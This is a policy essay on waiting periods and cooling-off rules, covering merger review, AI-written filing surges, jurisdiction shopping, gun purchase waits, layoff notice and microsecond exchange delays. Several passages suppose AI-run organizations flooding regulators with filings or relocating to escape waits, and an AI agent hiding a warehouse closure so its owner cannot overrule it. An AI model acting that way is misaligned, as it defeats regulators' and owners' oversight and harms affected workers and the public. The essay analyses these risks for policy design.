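In August 2021 the FTC began sending warning letters to companies whose deals it hadn't finished investigating. The letters said that the investigation would continue after the waiting period expired and that companies that closed their deals did so at their own risk.

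The letters gave the FTC no new power, since it could already challenge a completed merger. They may have made some buyers hesitate, or given their lawyers more leverage in negotiating who would pay if the government sued later. But a buyer that knew how rarely the agencies sue after closing had little reason to wait.

### Ten times as many filings

If a regulator has *W* staff hours before its deadline and receives *F* filings, the average time it can spend on each is

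*W* ÷ *F*.

Ten times as many filings leave a tenth of the time. Who suffers from this depends on the effect of silence.

Suppose a regulator has 30,000 staff hours a year and a proper review takes 30 hours. It receives 1,000 filings, 5% of which would do harm. For simplicity, assume that a proper review always finds the harm and a shorter one finds nothing. The number of filings then rises to 10,000, of which 5% are still harmful, and the staff choose at random which to review.

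| Result after one year | 1,000 filings | 10,000, silence permits | 10,000, silence forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours available per filing | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Proper reviews | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful acts that go ahead | 0 | 450 | 0 |
| Harmless acts still waiting | 0 | 0 | 8,550 |

If applications are approved automatically when the regulator misses its deadline, an overloaded regulator lets harmful acts go ahead, and other people are injured. The applicants notice nothing, so they have no reason to ask for a better-staffed regulator. If applicants must instead wait for a decision, the delay hurts them and the people who would have bought their products. A company that files at the end of the first year joins a queue of 9,000 and waits nine years.

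If the regulator's silence counts as approval, one harmful act goes through for every 19 harmless ones that would be delayed if silence counted as refusal. In the first year, then, silence should count as refusal only if a harmful act does more than 19 times as much damage as delaying a harmless one. A dangerous drug could easily meet that test, but a slightly larger antenna on an existing tower probably wouldn't. The 19-to-1 ratio depends only on the share of filings that are harmful, but the queue makes each delay longer every year.

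Officials rarely let a nine-year queue develop. They come under pressure to shorten reviews, as the FDA did with flavored e-cigarettes, and part of the burden then moves back to the public or to applicants with good products.

### Filings written by AI

AI makes a surge of filings more likely because it reduces the work of writing them far more than the work of judging them. The clearest case so far comes from the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. In July 2025 it said that one researcher had submitted more than 40 grant applications in a single round, and it suspected that AI had written some of the large batches it was receiving. From September 2025 it limited each lead researcher to six applications a year and stopped considering applications that AI had substantially written.

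British planning authorities decide whether people may build, and neighbors can object. In November 2025 the Guardian reported on Objector, a service that uses AI to find grounds for objecting to a neighbor's plans and drafts the letter for £45. A planning lawyer told the newspaper that some AI-written objections cited past decisions that didn't exist. Nobody seems to have measured how much AI-written objections delay decisions.

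The problem is better documented in the courts. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of cases in which a court dealt with material invented by AI, usually false citations. It passed 500 cases worldwide in late 2025. AI can invent a precedent in seconds, but the other side and the judge must search for it before they can be sure it isn't real.

There seems to be no documented case yet of a company using AI to overwhelm a regulator whose silence counts as consent. JD Nova's 4.5 million applications show that a determined company could file that many even before today's AI models existed.

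### What regulators can do about it

Fees discourage frivolous filings and can pay for more reviewers. A merger filing costs at least $35,000, so companies don't file casually, whereas e-cigarette makers paid nothing per application. A $100 fee would have cost JD Nova $450 million for its 4.5 million applications, and it would have made companies decide which products they meant to sell.

User fees help only if the agency may keep them and can hire in time. The White House has proposed using them to fund the CFTC's budget, with $410 million requested for fiscal 2027, but Congress has rejected similar ideas before. Even a well-funded agency needs months to recruit and train reviewers, while an AI-run organization could multiply its filings within a day.

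Completeness checks take less work than full reviews, and they worked well for the FDA in 2022, when it received nearly a million applications for products containing synthetic nicotine. According to FDA (2022), within five months the agency had refused more than 889,000 products because their applications didn't meet the minimum requirements, and had accepted just over 1,600 applications.

But a completeness check works as a filter only while the required documents take a lot of work to write. An AI system could have produced an environmental assessment for each of JD Nova's products. If an official then spent one minute on each, the 4.5 million assessments would take 75,000 hours, or a year's work for about 47 people, before anyone had looked at the health evidence. Requirements that involve the physical world, such as a clinical trial or laboratory samples, would remain more effective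 as filters.

A cap like the NIH's is harder to evade when it applies to individual researchers than when it applies to companies, because a company can set up subsidiaries to submit more applications. The regulator would have to count everything under common ownership as one applicant. A cap of six would also treat a company with seven good products worse than one with six bad ones, unless the company can choose which to submit first.

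Stopping the clock protects a regulator from an incomplete answer, but gives it little extra time if the applicant can use software to answer within an hour. The American merger rules handle this better, since a further 30-day wait begins only after the companies have complied with a second request. A regulator could also abuse the power by asking for documents it doesn't need, which would postpone deemed approval indefinitely.

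Automated triage, in which software selects the filings for people to read, offers the largest gain in the example above. If the software flagged 80% of the harmful filings and 6% of the harmless ones, it would send reviewers 400 harmful and 570 harmless filings, just within their capacity of 1,000. The number of harmful acts that go ahead would fall from 450 to 100, and if the regulator cleared all other filings immediately, there would be no queue.

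CFTC chairman Michael Selig told Congress in April 2026 that AI and automation were making up for lost staff, according to *CFTC Turns to AI as Staff Shrinks, Commodities Trading Evolves* (2026). But error rates measured on past filings may not hold for future ones, because an applicant with a similar model could rewrite a harmful filing until the regulator's model stopped flagging it.

Random checks would make it riskier to submit a misleading filing, but they also need staff. In the example, the regulator has time to review 30 of the 9,030 filings that the software didn't flag. It would find a harmful one about once every three years, so the checks would deter applicants only if the penalty were very large.

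## Can a company avoid a wait by acting in another jurisdiction?

A company that doesn't want to wait for an overloaded regulator may try to act in a country with a shorter wait or none. Whether this works depends on what connects the act to the country that imposes the wait.

| What the rule depends on | Example | How a company can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Where the act takes place | The FDA's 30-day wait before a company first tests a drug on people in the United States | Run the trial in Australia |
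| Where the company has its legal home | Delaware's proposed approval process for companies managed by AI | Incorporate somewhere else |
| Where the customers or the effects are | EU merger review, which depends mainly on the companies' sales in the EU | Give up the customers |

Rules based on customers' location are the hardest to escape, because a company that leaves the market loses income. Merger law largely works this way. American law, for example, generally exempts the purchase of foreign assets unless those assets produced sales in or into the United States above the filing threshold in the previous year.

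### Illumina and Grail

In September 2020 Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay about $8 billion for Grail, an American company developing blood tests that detect cancer early. Grail had no sales anywhere. The deal therefore fell below the merger thresholds of the EU and its member states, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024).

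The European Commission received a complaint about Illumina's deal and invited national authorities to refer it for review. France did, and five other countries joined its request. When the Commission accepted the case in April 2021, Illumina had to wait for its approval before closing. The FTC, which also opposed the deal, then dropped its request for a court order to stop the closing, because the European review already prevented it.

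Illumina closed the deal anyway in August 2021. The Commission later found that Illumina had weighed the likely fine against the fee it would owe if the purchase failed, and had considered what it could earn from closing early even if it eventually had to sell Grail. Risk & Compliance Platform Europe's *Illumina and GRAIL fined for implementing their acquisition without prior merger control* (2023) reproduces the Commission's statement.

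The Commission ordered Illumina to run Grail separately and banned the merger in September 2022. In July 2023 it fined Illumina €432 million, which was the legal maximum of 10% of the company's worldwide turnover. This was the largest gun-jumping fine any regulator had imposed, according to Davis Polk's *European Commission imposes highest ever gun-jumping fine* (2023). It was still only about 6% of the purchase price. A fine based on turnover is a weak deterrent when a company buys something worth more than its own yearly sales.

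On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no power to review the deal, because national authorities could not refer a merger they had no power to examine under their own law. The court reasoned that companies must be able to tell easily whether they need approval, and from whom. The Commission then withdrew its ban, its order to undo the merger and the fine, according to EU Reporter's *Commission withdraws several decisions in the Illumina/GRAIL case*.

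The ruling came too late to save the merger. Illumina had decided in December 2023 to give up Grail, after an American appeals court found substantial evidence for the FTC's concerns but vacated the agency's order over a legal error (Fierce Biotech, *EU high court hands Illumina consolation prize*). Grail became independent in June 2024, and Illumina kept a 14.5% stake. In April 2026 Grail sued the Commission (Crofts, 2026, *Grail seeks EU damages, costs over illegal veto on Illumina deal*), seeking €33 million plus interest (MLex, *Grail seeks €33m in compensation from EU over Illumina deal*).

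The two companies did not try to move anything abroad. The Commission lost because EU law measures a merger's effect on Europe mostly by past sales, and Grail's product was not yet on the market. Any rule based on customers has this gap when a company buys a start-up that doesn't have any yet.

### How countries have called in small deals since

Some countries give their competition authority a call-in power, the right to demand a filing for a deal below the thresholds. Nine EU members have this power, as do Iceland and Norway, according to Weil's *Catch Me If You Can Part II*. Because an authority with this power can review the deal under its own law, it may also be able to refer the deal to the European Commission.

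In 2024, Italy called in Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli AI company with negligible revenue, and referred it to the European Commission. The Commission accepted the referral and cleared the deal without conditions, but Nvidia still challenged the Commission's right to review it. The EU's General Court heard the case in March 2026 and does not seem to have ruled by early December. After the Nvidia referral, and until at least spring 2026, the Commission accepted no other small deal that a country had called in.

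National authorities have rarely used their power to call in mergers. Geoffrey Gray of Ireland's competition authority said in June 2026 that, apart from Italy, nearly all of the nine countries with the power had called in only one merger, and that another 12 countries were due to get it (Boyce (2026), in *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). Ireland called in a drug wholesaler's purchase of a software company. In August 2025 Denmark called in Uber's completed purchase of the owner of the taxi company Dantaxi.

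Gray considers call-in powers good for business because countries that adopt them can raise their ordinary thresholds. Ireland expected its new thresholds to cut the roughly 100 mergers it reviews each year by about half.

Companies can also avoid a wait by removing one country from a deal. Vanderlande, which makes baggage-handling systems, agreed in 2024 to buy Siemens Logistics for €300 million. When German officials objected, the companies restructured the purchase so that it no longer required a German filing, and closed most of it in May 2025. A German competitor kept complaining to the Commission. In March 2026 the companies notified the deal in Spain and Portugal, where the duty to file can depend on market share. Portugal asked the Commission to take the case, but the Commission refused because the companies had completed most of the deal over a year earlier. The Spanish and Portuguese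 reviews continued, according to Weil, so the deal could still be challenged even though Vanderlande had avoided the wait.

### One country holds up a $68.7 billion deal

Microsoft had much less room to avoid British review when it bought Activision Blizzard, the maker of *Call of Duty*. The companies announced the $68.7 billion deal in January 2022. In April 2023 Britain's CMA blocked it because Microsoft might withhold Activision's games from rival cloud gaming services, which stream games from remote servers. Three weeks later the European Commission approved the deal after Microsoft promised to license the games to such services. Slaughter and May's *CMA clears Microsoft's acquisition of Activision Blizzard* (2023) describes these events.

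In July an American judge refused to stop Microsoft's deal to buy Activision. By then, according to Daily Maverick, 38 jurisdictions had accepted the deal and only Britain was still preventing it from closing. Davis Polk noted that Microsoft would owe Activision $3 billion if the deal did not close by 18 July, but the companies agreed to extend the deadline.

Microsoft executives had hinted that they might close without British consent and withdraw Activision's games from Britain, according to Kotaku Australia. That would have been risky even if Microsoft had accepted the lost sales. The CMA's final order in August barred Microsoft from acquiring any interest in Activision for ten years without the CMA's consent, so withdrawing the games would not have made the purchase lawful. Microsoft also had offices, staff and customers in Britain, so it could not easily have ignored a British court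 order.

Microsoft instead agreed to let Ubisoft, another games publisher, buy the streaming rights outside the European Economic Area to all of Activision's PC and console games released over the next 15 years. The CMA cleared the new deal on 13 October 2023, and Microsoft closed it the same day. The CMA, a single national authority, had delayed the merger by about three months after the American ruling and changed who could license the games for streaming across most of the world. The FTC dropped its challenge only in May 2025 (Perlman (2025), in *FTC Finally Drops Challenge To Microsoft-Activision Deal*).

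In *Microsoft concession a gamechanger that will promote competition*, the CMA presents the concession as a victory no other agency won. But the European Commission thought the original licensing promises fully solved the problem and would even help competition. If the Commission was right, the extra delay achieved very little.

Worldwide deals are exposed to this kind of disagreement because the authority in any large market can stop them. Suppose 39 authorities review a harmless merger and each has a 1% chance of wrongly blocking it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one will block it is 1 − 0.99³⁹, or about 32%. The real risk is smaller, since authorities share evidence and most follow the larger agencies. But a company that wants to sell everywhere can't choose the most lenient authority, because it has to satisfy the strictest one whose market it is unwilling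 to leave.

### Early drug trials can move

A drug company can find a safe dose without American patients. In Australia, an ethics committee approves an early trial and the company then notifies the national regulator (Clinical Leader, 2026). DCRI's *Phase I Trials Action Policy Summit Meeting Brief* (2026) reports that trials there can begin less than 70 days after the company settles its final plan, and that Australia has high-quality data and a "remarkable safety record".

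Clinical trials have been moving abroad in large numbers for years. The US health department, HHS, reported in 2010 that more than half of all clinical trial sites were outside the United States, and that 80% of applications to sell a drug in the US contained foreign data. In April 2026 Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said China had started four times as many phase 1 trials as the United States since at least 2024. These figures appear in Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). They don't show how many of the foreign trials would otherwise have taken place in the United States, since China also has a growing drug industry of its own.

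The 30-day wait explains little of the movement. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that companies need 18–24 months to get an early trial started in the United States, so the wait is only about 5% of that time. Makary said it took an average of 380 days from a company's first request for FDA advice to the go-ahead. HHS's *Operation Trialblazer* ends the same 380 days at the company's application, so the 30-day wait would be additional. After that, ethics review and hospital contracts can add as much as 13 months, according to Clinical Leader.

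IFP blames much of the delay on unclear and excessive requirements for manufacturing the drug. If that is right, companies go abroad mainly to avoid the work that American officials expect before the wait begins.

More flexible rules in China let researchers with funding start testing some advanced treatments, such as cell and gene therapy, on people sooner. HHS acknowledges that this involves "some tradeoffs around oversight and quality control".

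The United States is now shortening its process in response. BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) reports that the FDA planned to select outside reviewers by the end of 2026 for a faster route into human trials, with the first applications in 2027. A country whose rules apply only within its borders may have to relax them as companies leave, even if it thinks the rules protect patients.

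A company that tests a drug abroad avoids only the wait before testing. It still needs FDA approval to sell the drug to Americans, and the agency can refuse to rely on a foreign trial that was badly run or that it cannot inspect.

### Treatments for patients who travel

Some companies also avoid the final gate by asking patients to come to them. Próspera is a zone on the Honduran island of Roatán that writes many of its own business rules. There, Minicircle, a company from Austin, Texas, has offered an injection carrying DNA instructions for making more follistatin, a protein linked to muscle growth. According to Öku-Büro's *Das ewige Leben als Geschäftsmodell*, the company only had to take out insurance and have participants confirm that they understood the risks. Minicircle's co-founder said the company worked in Honduras because it could get things done much faster there.

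In June 2026, Minicircle had a waiting list for a second gene therapy, meant to raise levels of klotho, a protein involved in ageing. Customers would travel to Honduras, the Bahamas or Panama for it. No rigorous clinical trial had tested the treatment (Flook, 2026, in *Unregulated gene therapy for longevity to launch*).

Nobody seems to have published reliable figures on how many people have been treated in Próspera or how they fared. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, another company there, Unlimited Bio, says most of its patients come from outside Honduras, and its representative doubts that the FDA would accept data from the zone. The company planned a trial combining two gene therapies in a few healthy people. The medical ethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch told MIT Technology Review that such a small study could not support firm conclusions. One of the two therapies, a muscle treatment,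 was already on sale in Honduras and Mexico.

According to a registry entry copied by Syfrah, a study of a combined follistatin and klotho treatment gives every participant the injection and compares their memory and attention scores before and after. People often score better when they repeat such tests, so without an untreated group the researchers could mistake improvement from practice for an effect of the treatment.

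Próspera's legal basis is uncertain. Honduras repealed the law behind the zone in 2022, and the country's supreme court declared such zones unconstitutional in 2024, although Próspera kept operating. A company that moves abroad to avoid the risk of refusal at home takes on the risk that the host country will reverse its policy.

A company has little need to move to another jurisdiction if officials rarely enforce the ban where it already operates, and many sellers of unapproved treatments don't move. CIDRAP's *Unapproved stem-cell therapies marketed to people with long COVID* describes a study that found 38 businesses marketing such treatments through 60 clinics, almost all in the United States and Mexico.

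Some American states have begun to open similar routes. In 2025, Montana created licenses for clinics to offer drugs that have completed only phase 1 trials, and patients don't have to be dying to receive them. Florida passed a law the same year that lets doctors treat wounds, pain and orthopedic problems with some stem-cell treatments that the FDA hasn't approved, provided they tell the patient.

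Neither state can lift the federal ban on shipping unapproved drugs across state lines. The federal exception for experimental drugs covers only patients with life-threatening conditions who have run out of approved options. So a Montana clinic could have a valid state license and still struggle to find a manufacturer willing to supply it.

### What an AI-run organization could move

There seems to be no documented case of an AI-run organization going abroad to avoid a wait, so the best guide is what ordinary companies can do. Computation looks easy to move because a company can rent servers in another country and send them work within minutes. Training the largest models is harder to move because it needs huge amounts of chips and electricity, and a new data center takes months or years to build.

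Incorporation is even easier to move to another jurisdiction. An AI-run organization that Delaware's committee turned down could form an ordinary company in another state or country, with a nominal human manager. American courts generally apply the law of the place of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, so other states might have to accept the arrangement. They could still apply their own safety, employment and consumer protection rules to the company's business.

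Trading can move if a foreign exchange offers a similar contract. The prediction market Polymarket paid $1.4 million in 2022 to settle charges that it had offered event contracts without registering with the CFTC. It then barred American customers and kept operating abroad. In 2025 it bought a small licensed exchange for $112 million, 80 times the penalty, to regain lawful access to Americans, even though it could run its market almost anywhere.

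A buyer in Singapore who acquires more than 5% of a listed American company's shares must file the same public report as a buyer in New York, because the duty depends on which company issued the shares.

An organization is most exposed to a country's enforcement when it sells to residents or owns assets there. Officials can stop goods at the border, order banks to block payments and ask a court to seize a warehouse or freeze shares. They have less power over software sold from abroad, especially if customers can disguise their location, as some of Polymarket's American users reportedly did.

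A legislature can control work that a company does abroad by setting conditions on sales at home. A company that wants to use an Australian trial to win American approval has to meet the FDA's standards for ethics and record-keeping, even though the FDA doesn't govern Australian hospitals. A country could likewise refuse to admit an AI-run organization's product unless the organization had waited at an earlier stage, wherever that stage took place. Inspectors would need access to foreign records to check. The condition also wouldn't affect an organization that made its money on foreign exchanges and never needed the country's customers.

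## Do cooling-off periods change what people and organizations decide?

A cooling-off period gives people time to reconsider their own decisions. It needs no official, unlike most waiting periods, which officials use to examine an act. Legislators can postpone the act, as some American states do by making people wait several days to collect a gun they have bought. Or they can let the act take effect at once and allow a few days to cancel it, as with a purchase from a door-to-door seller.

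Both designs assume that people make some choices in a temporary state, such as anger, despair or excitement, and would reject them once it passed. Economists call one form of this mistake projection bias, in which people expect to keep wanting what they want now. Michael Conlin, Ted O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang tested for it with mail-order records in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007). They found that customers were more likely to return winter clothing ordered on colder days, with a 30°F drop in the order-day temperature raising the chance of a return by about 4%. The effect is small, but one day's weather barely predicts how useful a coat will be.

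### Waiting to collect a handgun

The case for a delay is strongest in suicide prevention. A suicidal crisis can pass within hours or days, and attempts with a firearm are the most likely to be fatal, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*. Someone who can't get a gun during the crisis may therefore survive it.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, compared gun deaths before and after every change in state waiting periods from 1970 to 2014, using the trend in other states as a baseline. They estimated that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7–11%. On those figures, the 17 jurisdictions with waiting periods avoided about 750 gun homicides a year, and waiting periods in the rest of the country would have prevented another 910.

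Luca and colleagues ran a second test using the Brady Act, a federal law that from 1994 to 1998 imposed a wait of up to five business days on many states that had none. Congress chose the date, so the change was less likely to be a response to local crime. The researchers again found a large fall in gun homicides.

Other researchers have found much smaller effects, especially on homicide.

| Study | Gun homicides | Gun suicides |
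|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | Down about 17% | Down 7–11% |
| Ludwig and Cook (2000), on the Brady Act | No significant change | Down only among people aged 55 and over |
| Griffin Edwards and colleagues (2018), on purchase delays | No significant change | Down 2–5% |
| *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* | Down 1% (range: down 13% to up 14%) | Down 2% (range: down 9% to up 6%) |

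The ranges in the last row are 95% intervals for a law's effect from the fifth year after it began. A 17% fall in homicides is outside the range for homicides. The same study estimates that all gun deaths fell by 5%, which is odd because suicides and homicides make up nearly all gun deaths and neither fell by more than 2%. The discrepancy suggests that such estimates are imprecise.

A 17% fall in homicides is also hard to reconcile with where criminals get their guns. In a 2016 federal survey of prisoners who had a gun during their offense, only about 10% had obtained it from a shop or other retail source. People who kill a partner or relative may be more likely to have bought the gun themselves, and a waiting period may deter people who buy for others. Even so, to reduce homicides by 17%, a waiting period would have to prevent a remarkably large share of the killings it could affect.

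The effect of a wait is also hard to separate from the effect of a background check, because most of the older waits gave officials time to run one. The appeals court that ruled on New Mexico's wait found that, until the 1990s, no state made buyers wait longer than the check required. Luca and colleagues adjusted for background checks, but a fall in deaths after a waiting-period law could still come partly from better checks. Ludwig and Cook's results help separate the two effects, because gun suicides among older people fell more in states that gained both a wait and checks than in states that gained only checks.

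Evidence from gun sales also suggests that some buyers change their minds. Demand for guns surged in late 2012, after President Obama's re-election and the school shooting at Sandy Hook. *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides* (Christoph Koenig and David Schindler, 2023) found that handgun sales rose less in states that delayed purchases, and that homicide rates there were slightly lower. A few days' wait would be unlikely to deter a buyer with a lasting wish for a gun.

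Other buyers are still suicidal when the waiting period ends. Garen Wintemute and colleagues (1999) followed people who bought handguns in California in 1991, when the state required a 15-day wait. In the first week after the purchase, their rate of gun suicide was 57 times that of the general population.

The best-supported effect is a modest fall in suicides. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* cites a review that rates the evidence for it as "moderate". About 27,000 Americans die by gun suicide each year, so even a 2% reduction nationwide would save about 540 lives a year.

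### The constitutional challenge to gun waits

New Mexico began requiring a seven-day wait for most gun purchases in May 2024. Samuel Ortega, a retired police officer who already owned several guns, tried to buy another the day the law took effect and passed the background check immediately. He and another buyer sued. Because Ortega already had guns, a week's delay could do little to prevent him from shooting someone on impulse, but the law made no exception for people with a gun at home.

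In August 2025 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the wait was probably unconstitutional. Judge Tymkovich (2025) wrote for the majority in *Ortega v. Grisham* that the government generally "cannot delay the exercise of a right" because people might misuse it without time to reflect. He compared the wait to a mandatory one-week pause before publishing a news story.

The court refused to rehear the case in December. In August 2026 the trial judge permanently barred New Mexico from enforcing the wait against the two buyers but maintained that the law was constitutional, according to the Mountain States Legal Foundation, which represented the buyers. The state kept enforcing the wait against everyone else until gun groups sued again in October. It then agreed to a court order against enforcement, according to a statement by one of those groups in JPFO's *New Mexico Agrees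 to Halt Enforcement of Firearms Purchase Waiting Period* (2026). Cam Edwards reported on 24 November that a federal court had halted the wait (*New Mexico's Gun Waiting Period Gets Shut Down in Federal Court*, 2026).

The First Circuit took the opposite view of Maine's 72-hour wait, treating it as merely a condition on the sale of guns. On 19 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review that decision, although the two appeals courts disagree (Edwards, 2026, *Supreme Court Turns Away Challenge to Maine's Waiting Period Law*). The Maine case continues in the trial court.

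*Ortega* probably has little bearing on most waiting periods for organizations, since no company has a constitutional right to complete a merger on the day it chooses. But a law that made organizations wait before publishing would face a similar objection.

### The right to cancel a doorstep sale

Since 1974, an FTC rule has let Americans cancel many purchases made at home or at a seller's temporary premises until midnight on the third business day. It covers sales of at least $25 at home and $130 elsewhere. The seller must tell the buyer about this right aloud and supply two copies of a cancellation form. If the buyer cancels, the seller has ten business days to refund the money.

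Buyers seldom use their right to cancel. In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses subject to cooling-off rules, which reported that very few customers canceled. Sovern calls the written notices a "natural experiment in illusory consumer protection" in the paper's subtitle.

Few cancellations might also mean that most customers are happy, or that sellers use less pressure because they know a customer can back out. The survey can't rule out either explanation. But many people who regret a purchase probably do nothing about it. They have to remember the deadline, find the form and send it, and perhaps admit to themselves that a stranger talked them into buying. They may have grown attached to what they bought.

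A gun buyer who has second thoughts during the wait can drop the purchase by staying at home. Suppose that 100 people buy something on impulse, 20 regret it within three days, and two of those 20 take the trouble to use their right to cancel. If all 100 instead had to come back after three days to complete the purchase, the 20 would stay away, and so might a few others, say four, who forgot or were busy. The delay would stop 24 sales, including four that the buyers still wanted.

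A right to cancel also cannot undo harm that has already happened. Returning a gun on the third day does not help someone who was shot with it on the first night. Cancellation suits purchases that are easy to reverse, such as a vacuum cleaner, because satisfied buyers don't have to wait. When an act is hard to reverse, only a delay beforehand protects people who would have changed their minds.

### Strikes and mass layoffs

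The best-known American cooling-off period for organizations comes from the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. If a strike or lockout threatens national health or safety, the president can appoint a board to report on the dispute and then ask a federal court for an injunction that stops the strike or lockout for up to 80 days. The two sides must keep negotiating with the help of federal mediators. After 60 days the board reports again and publishes the employer's last offer. Officials then have 15 days to hold a secret ballot of the workers on that offer and five more to certify the result. If there is still no agreement, the court must lift the injunction, and the workers may strike.

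Presidents have used this procedure about three dozen times, most recently in 2002. In the steel strike of 1959, half a million workers had been out for almost four months when the injunction took effect. The two sides settled in January 1960, about three weeks before the injunction was due to end. In 2002, employers locked out dockworkers at 29 West Coast ports. The ports reopened under an injunction, and the parties reached a tentative agreement within seven weeks.

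In other disputes, the injunction only postponed the strike. Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts walked out again after injunctions ended in 1962, 1964 and 1968. In March 1978, nearly all of the roughly 160,000 striking coal miners ignored a temporary order to return to work. The judge declined to extend it, and the miners settled a week later.

The secret ballots are a fair test of whether the workers used the time to reconsider, and they nearly always rejected the employer's last offer. Some may still have had second thoughts, since accepting an old offer would have weakened the union while it was bargaining for a better one. But the votes suggest that when the 80 days helped, it was by giving negotiators more time while the mills and ports kept working. Customers could also build up stocks in case the strike resumed.

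Mandatory notice of layoffs gives time to people other than the employer. Under the WARN Act of 1988, American employers with at least 100 workers must generally give 60 days' notice to the workers or their union, the state and the local government before closing a plant or making mass layoffs. None of them can veto the decision, but workers can look for other jobs, and officials can arrange retraining or try to find a buyer for the plant.

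In *Mandatory Advance Notice of Layoff*, Jonas Cederlöf and colleagues found that Swedish workers entitled to longer layoff notice spent less time out of work and found better-paid jobs. Their employers also paid more severance in exchange for shortening the notice, which can leave both sides better off if the worker has little left to do.

The American law is easy to ignore. The US General Accounting Office estimated in 2003 that employers had given notice in only about a third of the closures and mass layoffs that appeared to require it. An employer that gives no notice owes each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits, roughly what it would have paid during the notice period, so it gains little by complying unless it still needs the work done.

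### When an AI system makes the decision

An AI system doesn't calm down overnight, so a wait alone is unlikely to change its decision. Many AI models give somewhat different answers to the same question, but correcting for that takes seconds. Suppose an agent wrongly approves a purchase in one run out of 20 by chance. If two independent runs must agree, the error rate falls to one in 400. But if the agent is relying on a false figure, both runs will make the same mistake, and so will a run next month unless somebody corrects the figure.

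An AI agent's context, the text it is working from, is perhaps the closest thing it has to a passing state. A deceptive message there may lead the agent to a choice that a copy that hadn't read it would reject. The remedy is to remove the message and run the agent again, which can be done without a waiting period once someone suspects the message.

An agent also would not forget to send a cancellation form or fail to return and confirm a purchase, so human inertia would no longer make the two kinds of cooling-off period perform differently. A delay would still be better than a right to cancel when an act does immediate harm, but only if the agent, or somebody with power over it, had a reason to stop.

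A reason to change the decision during a waiting period would usually have to come from outside. Suppose an AI agent running a retailer decides to close a warehouse with 300 workers. If it keeps the plan secret for 60 days, it will probably close the warehouse on day 60. If it has to announce the plan on day one, the workers can look for jobs or offer to change their shifts, another company may bid for the building, and the owner may learn of the plan from a newspaper and overrule the agent. By day 60, the agent may have new facts to consider or new orders.

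Lawmakers who want a waiting period to protect people who object to a plan have to decide who receives notice and what the recipients may do about it. Workers who receive a layoff notice, for example, can prepare for the closure but can't stop it. The law has to let some objectors ask an official or a judge to halt the plan, and the wait has to be long enough for them to learn of it, get advice and be heard.

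## What do delays of microseconds do on a stock exchange?

Some stock exchanges impose delays too short for any person to notice, to protect traders from rivals who can react a few millionths of a second sooner. People who object to a plan need much longer, days or weeks, to respond.

### The race for outdated prices

The same American shares trade on many exchanges at once. A market maker is a firm that posts prices at which it will buy and sell, and it earns the difference between them, called the spread. Suppose a market maker offers a share at $10.00 on two exchanges, and heavy buying lifts the price on the first to $10.01. The market maker wants to raise its price on the second exchange to match. If a faster trader's order arrives there first, the trader buys at $10.00 and can resell at $10.01. Traders call this latency arbitrage, where latency is the time a message takes to arrive and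 have its effect.

Information takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centers in New Jersey, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026).

A market maker can be too late to cancel an outdated quote even if nobody is faster, because an exchange's computer handles orders one at a time. Suppose six equally fast firms see the same news. One is the market maker, which tries to cancel its quote while the other five try to trade against it. The market maker comes first only one time in six, so it charges everyone a wider spread to cover its losses.

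Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured one such race between a futures contract and a fund that both track the S&P 500 share index. When the price of one moved before the other, a trader could profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. The median price gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011. Over those years, firms spent heavily on speed, including about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip between New York and Chicago from 16 milliseconds to 13. The spending changed which firms made the profit, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per futures contract.

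That study covered a single pair of investments, worth about $75 million a year to the winners. To measure the whole problem, researchers also needed data on the losers, but ordinary market data leave out failed orders. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) used 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel.

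| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Frequency | 537 races a day in the average FTSE 100 share, about one a minute |
| Winning margin | Most often 5–10 microseconds |
| Share of trading | About 22% of FTSE 100 volume |
| Average prize | About £2 |
| Concentration | Six firms win 82% of the races |
| Cost to other trading | About 0.5 basis points, or 50p on a £10,000 trade |
| Total prize, worldwide | About $5 billion a year (range: $2.3–8.4 billion) |

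Some races are so close that chance decides them. In about 4%, the first loser's message reached the exchange before the winner's, but the exchange's machines happened to process the winner's first.

Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending these races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. They concede that households saving for retirement needn't worry about half a basis point, though it adds up for a large fund. The 17% comes from a model in which market makers pass on their savings, and the researchers extrapolated the worldwide total from nine weeks of data in one country. Their figures for the frequency and speed of the races are much firmer, because they observed these directly.

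### Inside the 350 microseconds

The American exchange IEX creates its 350-microsecond delay by sending every incoming order through a coil of optical fiber. The coil was 38 miles long until 2024, when IEX moved its main data center and lengthened the fiber to keep the delay the same. Price data from other exchanges don't pass through the coil.

IEX designed the delay to protect pegged orders, which are hidden orders whose price the exchange keeps tied to the best price on any American exchange. The table is based on an example in IEX's *Breaking Down M-Peg and D-Peg*, in which an investor has a pegged order to buy at the best bid, the highest price anyone is offering to pay.

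| Microseconds after the price changes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The best bid elsewhere falls from $10.00 to $9.99, and a fast trader sends IEX an order to sell at $10.00 |
| 0–350 | The trader's order travels through the coil |
| About 300 | IEX has received the new price and lowered the investor's pegged order to $9.99 |
| 350 | The trader's order leaves the coil and finds nobody paying $10.00 |

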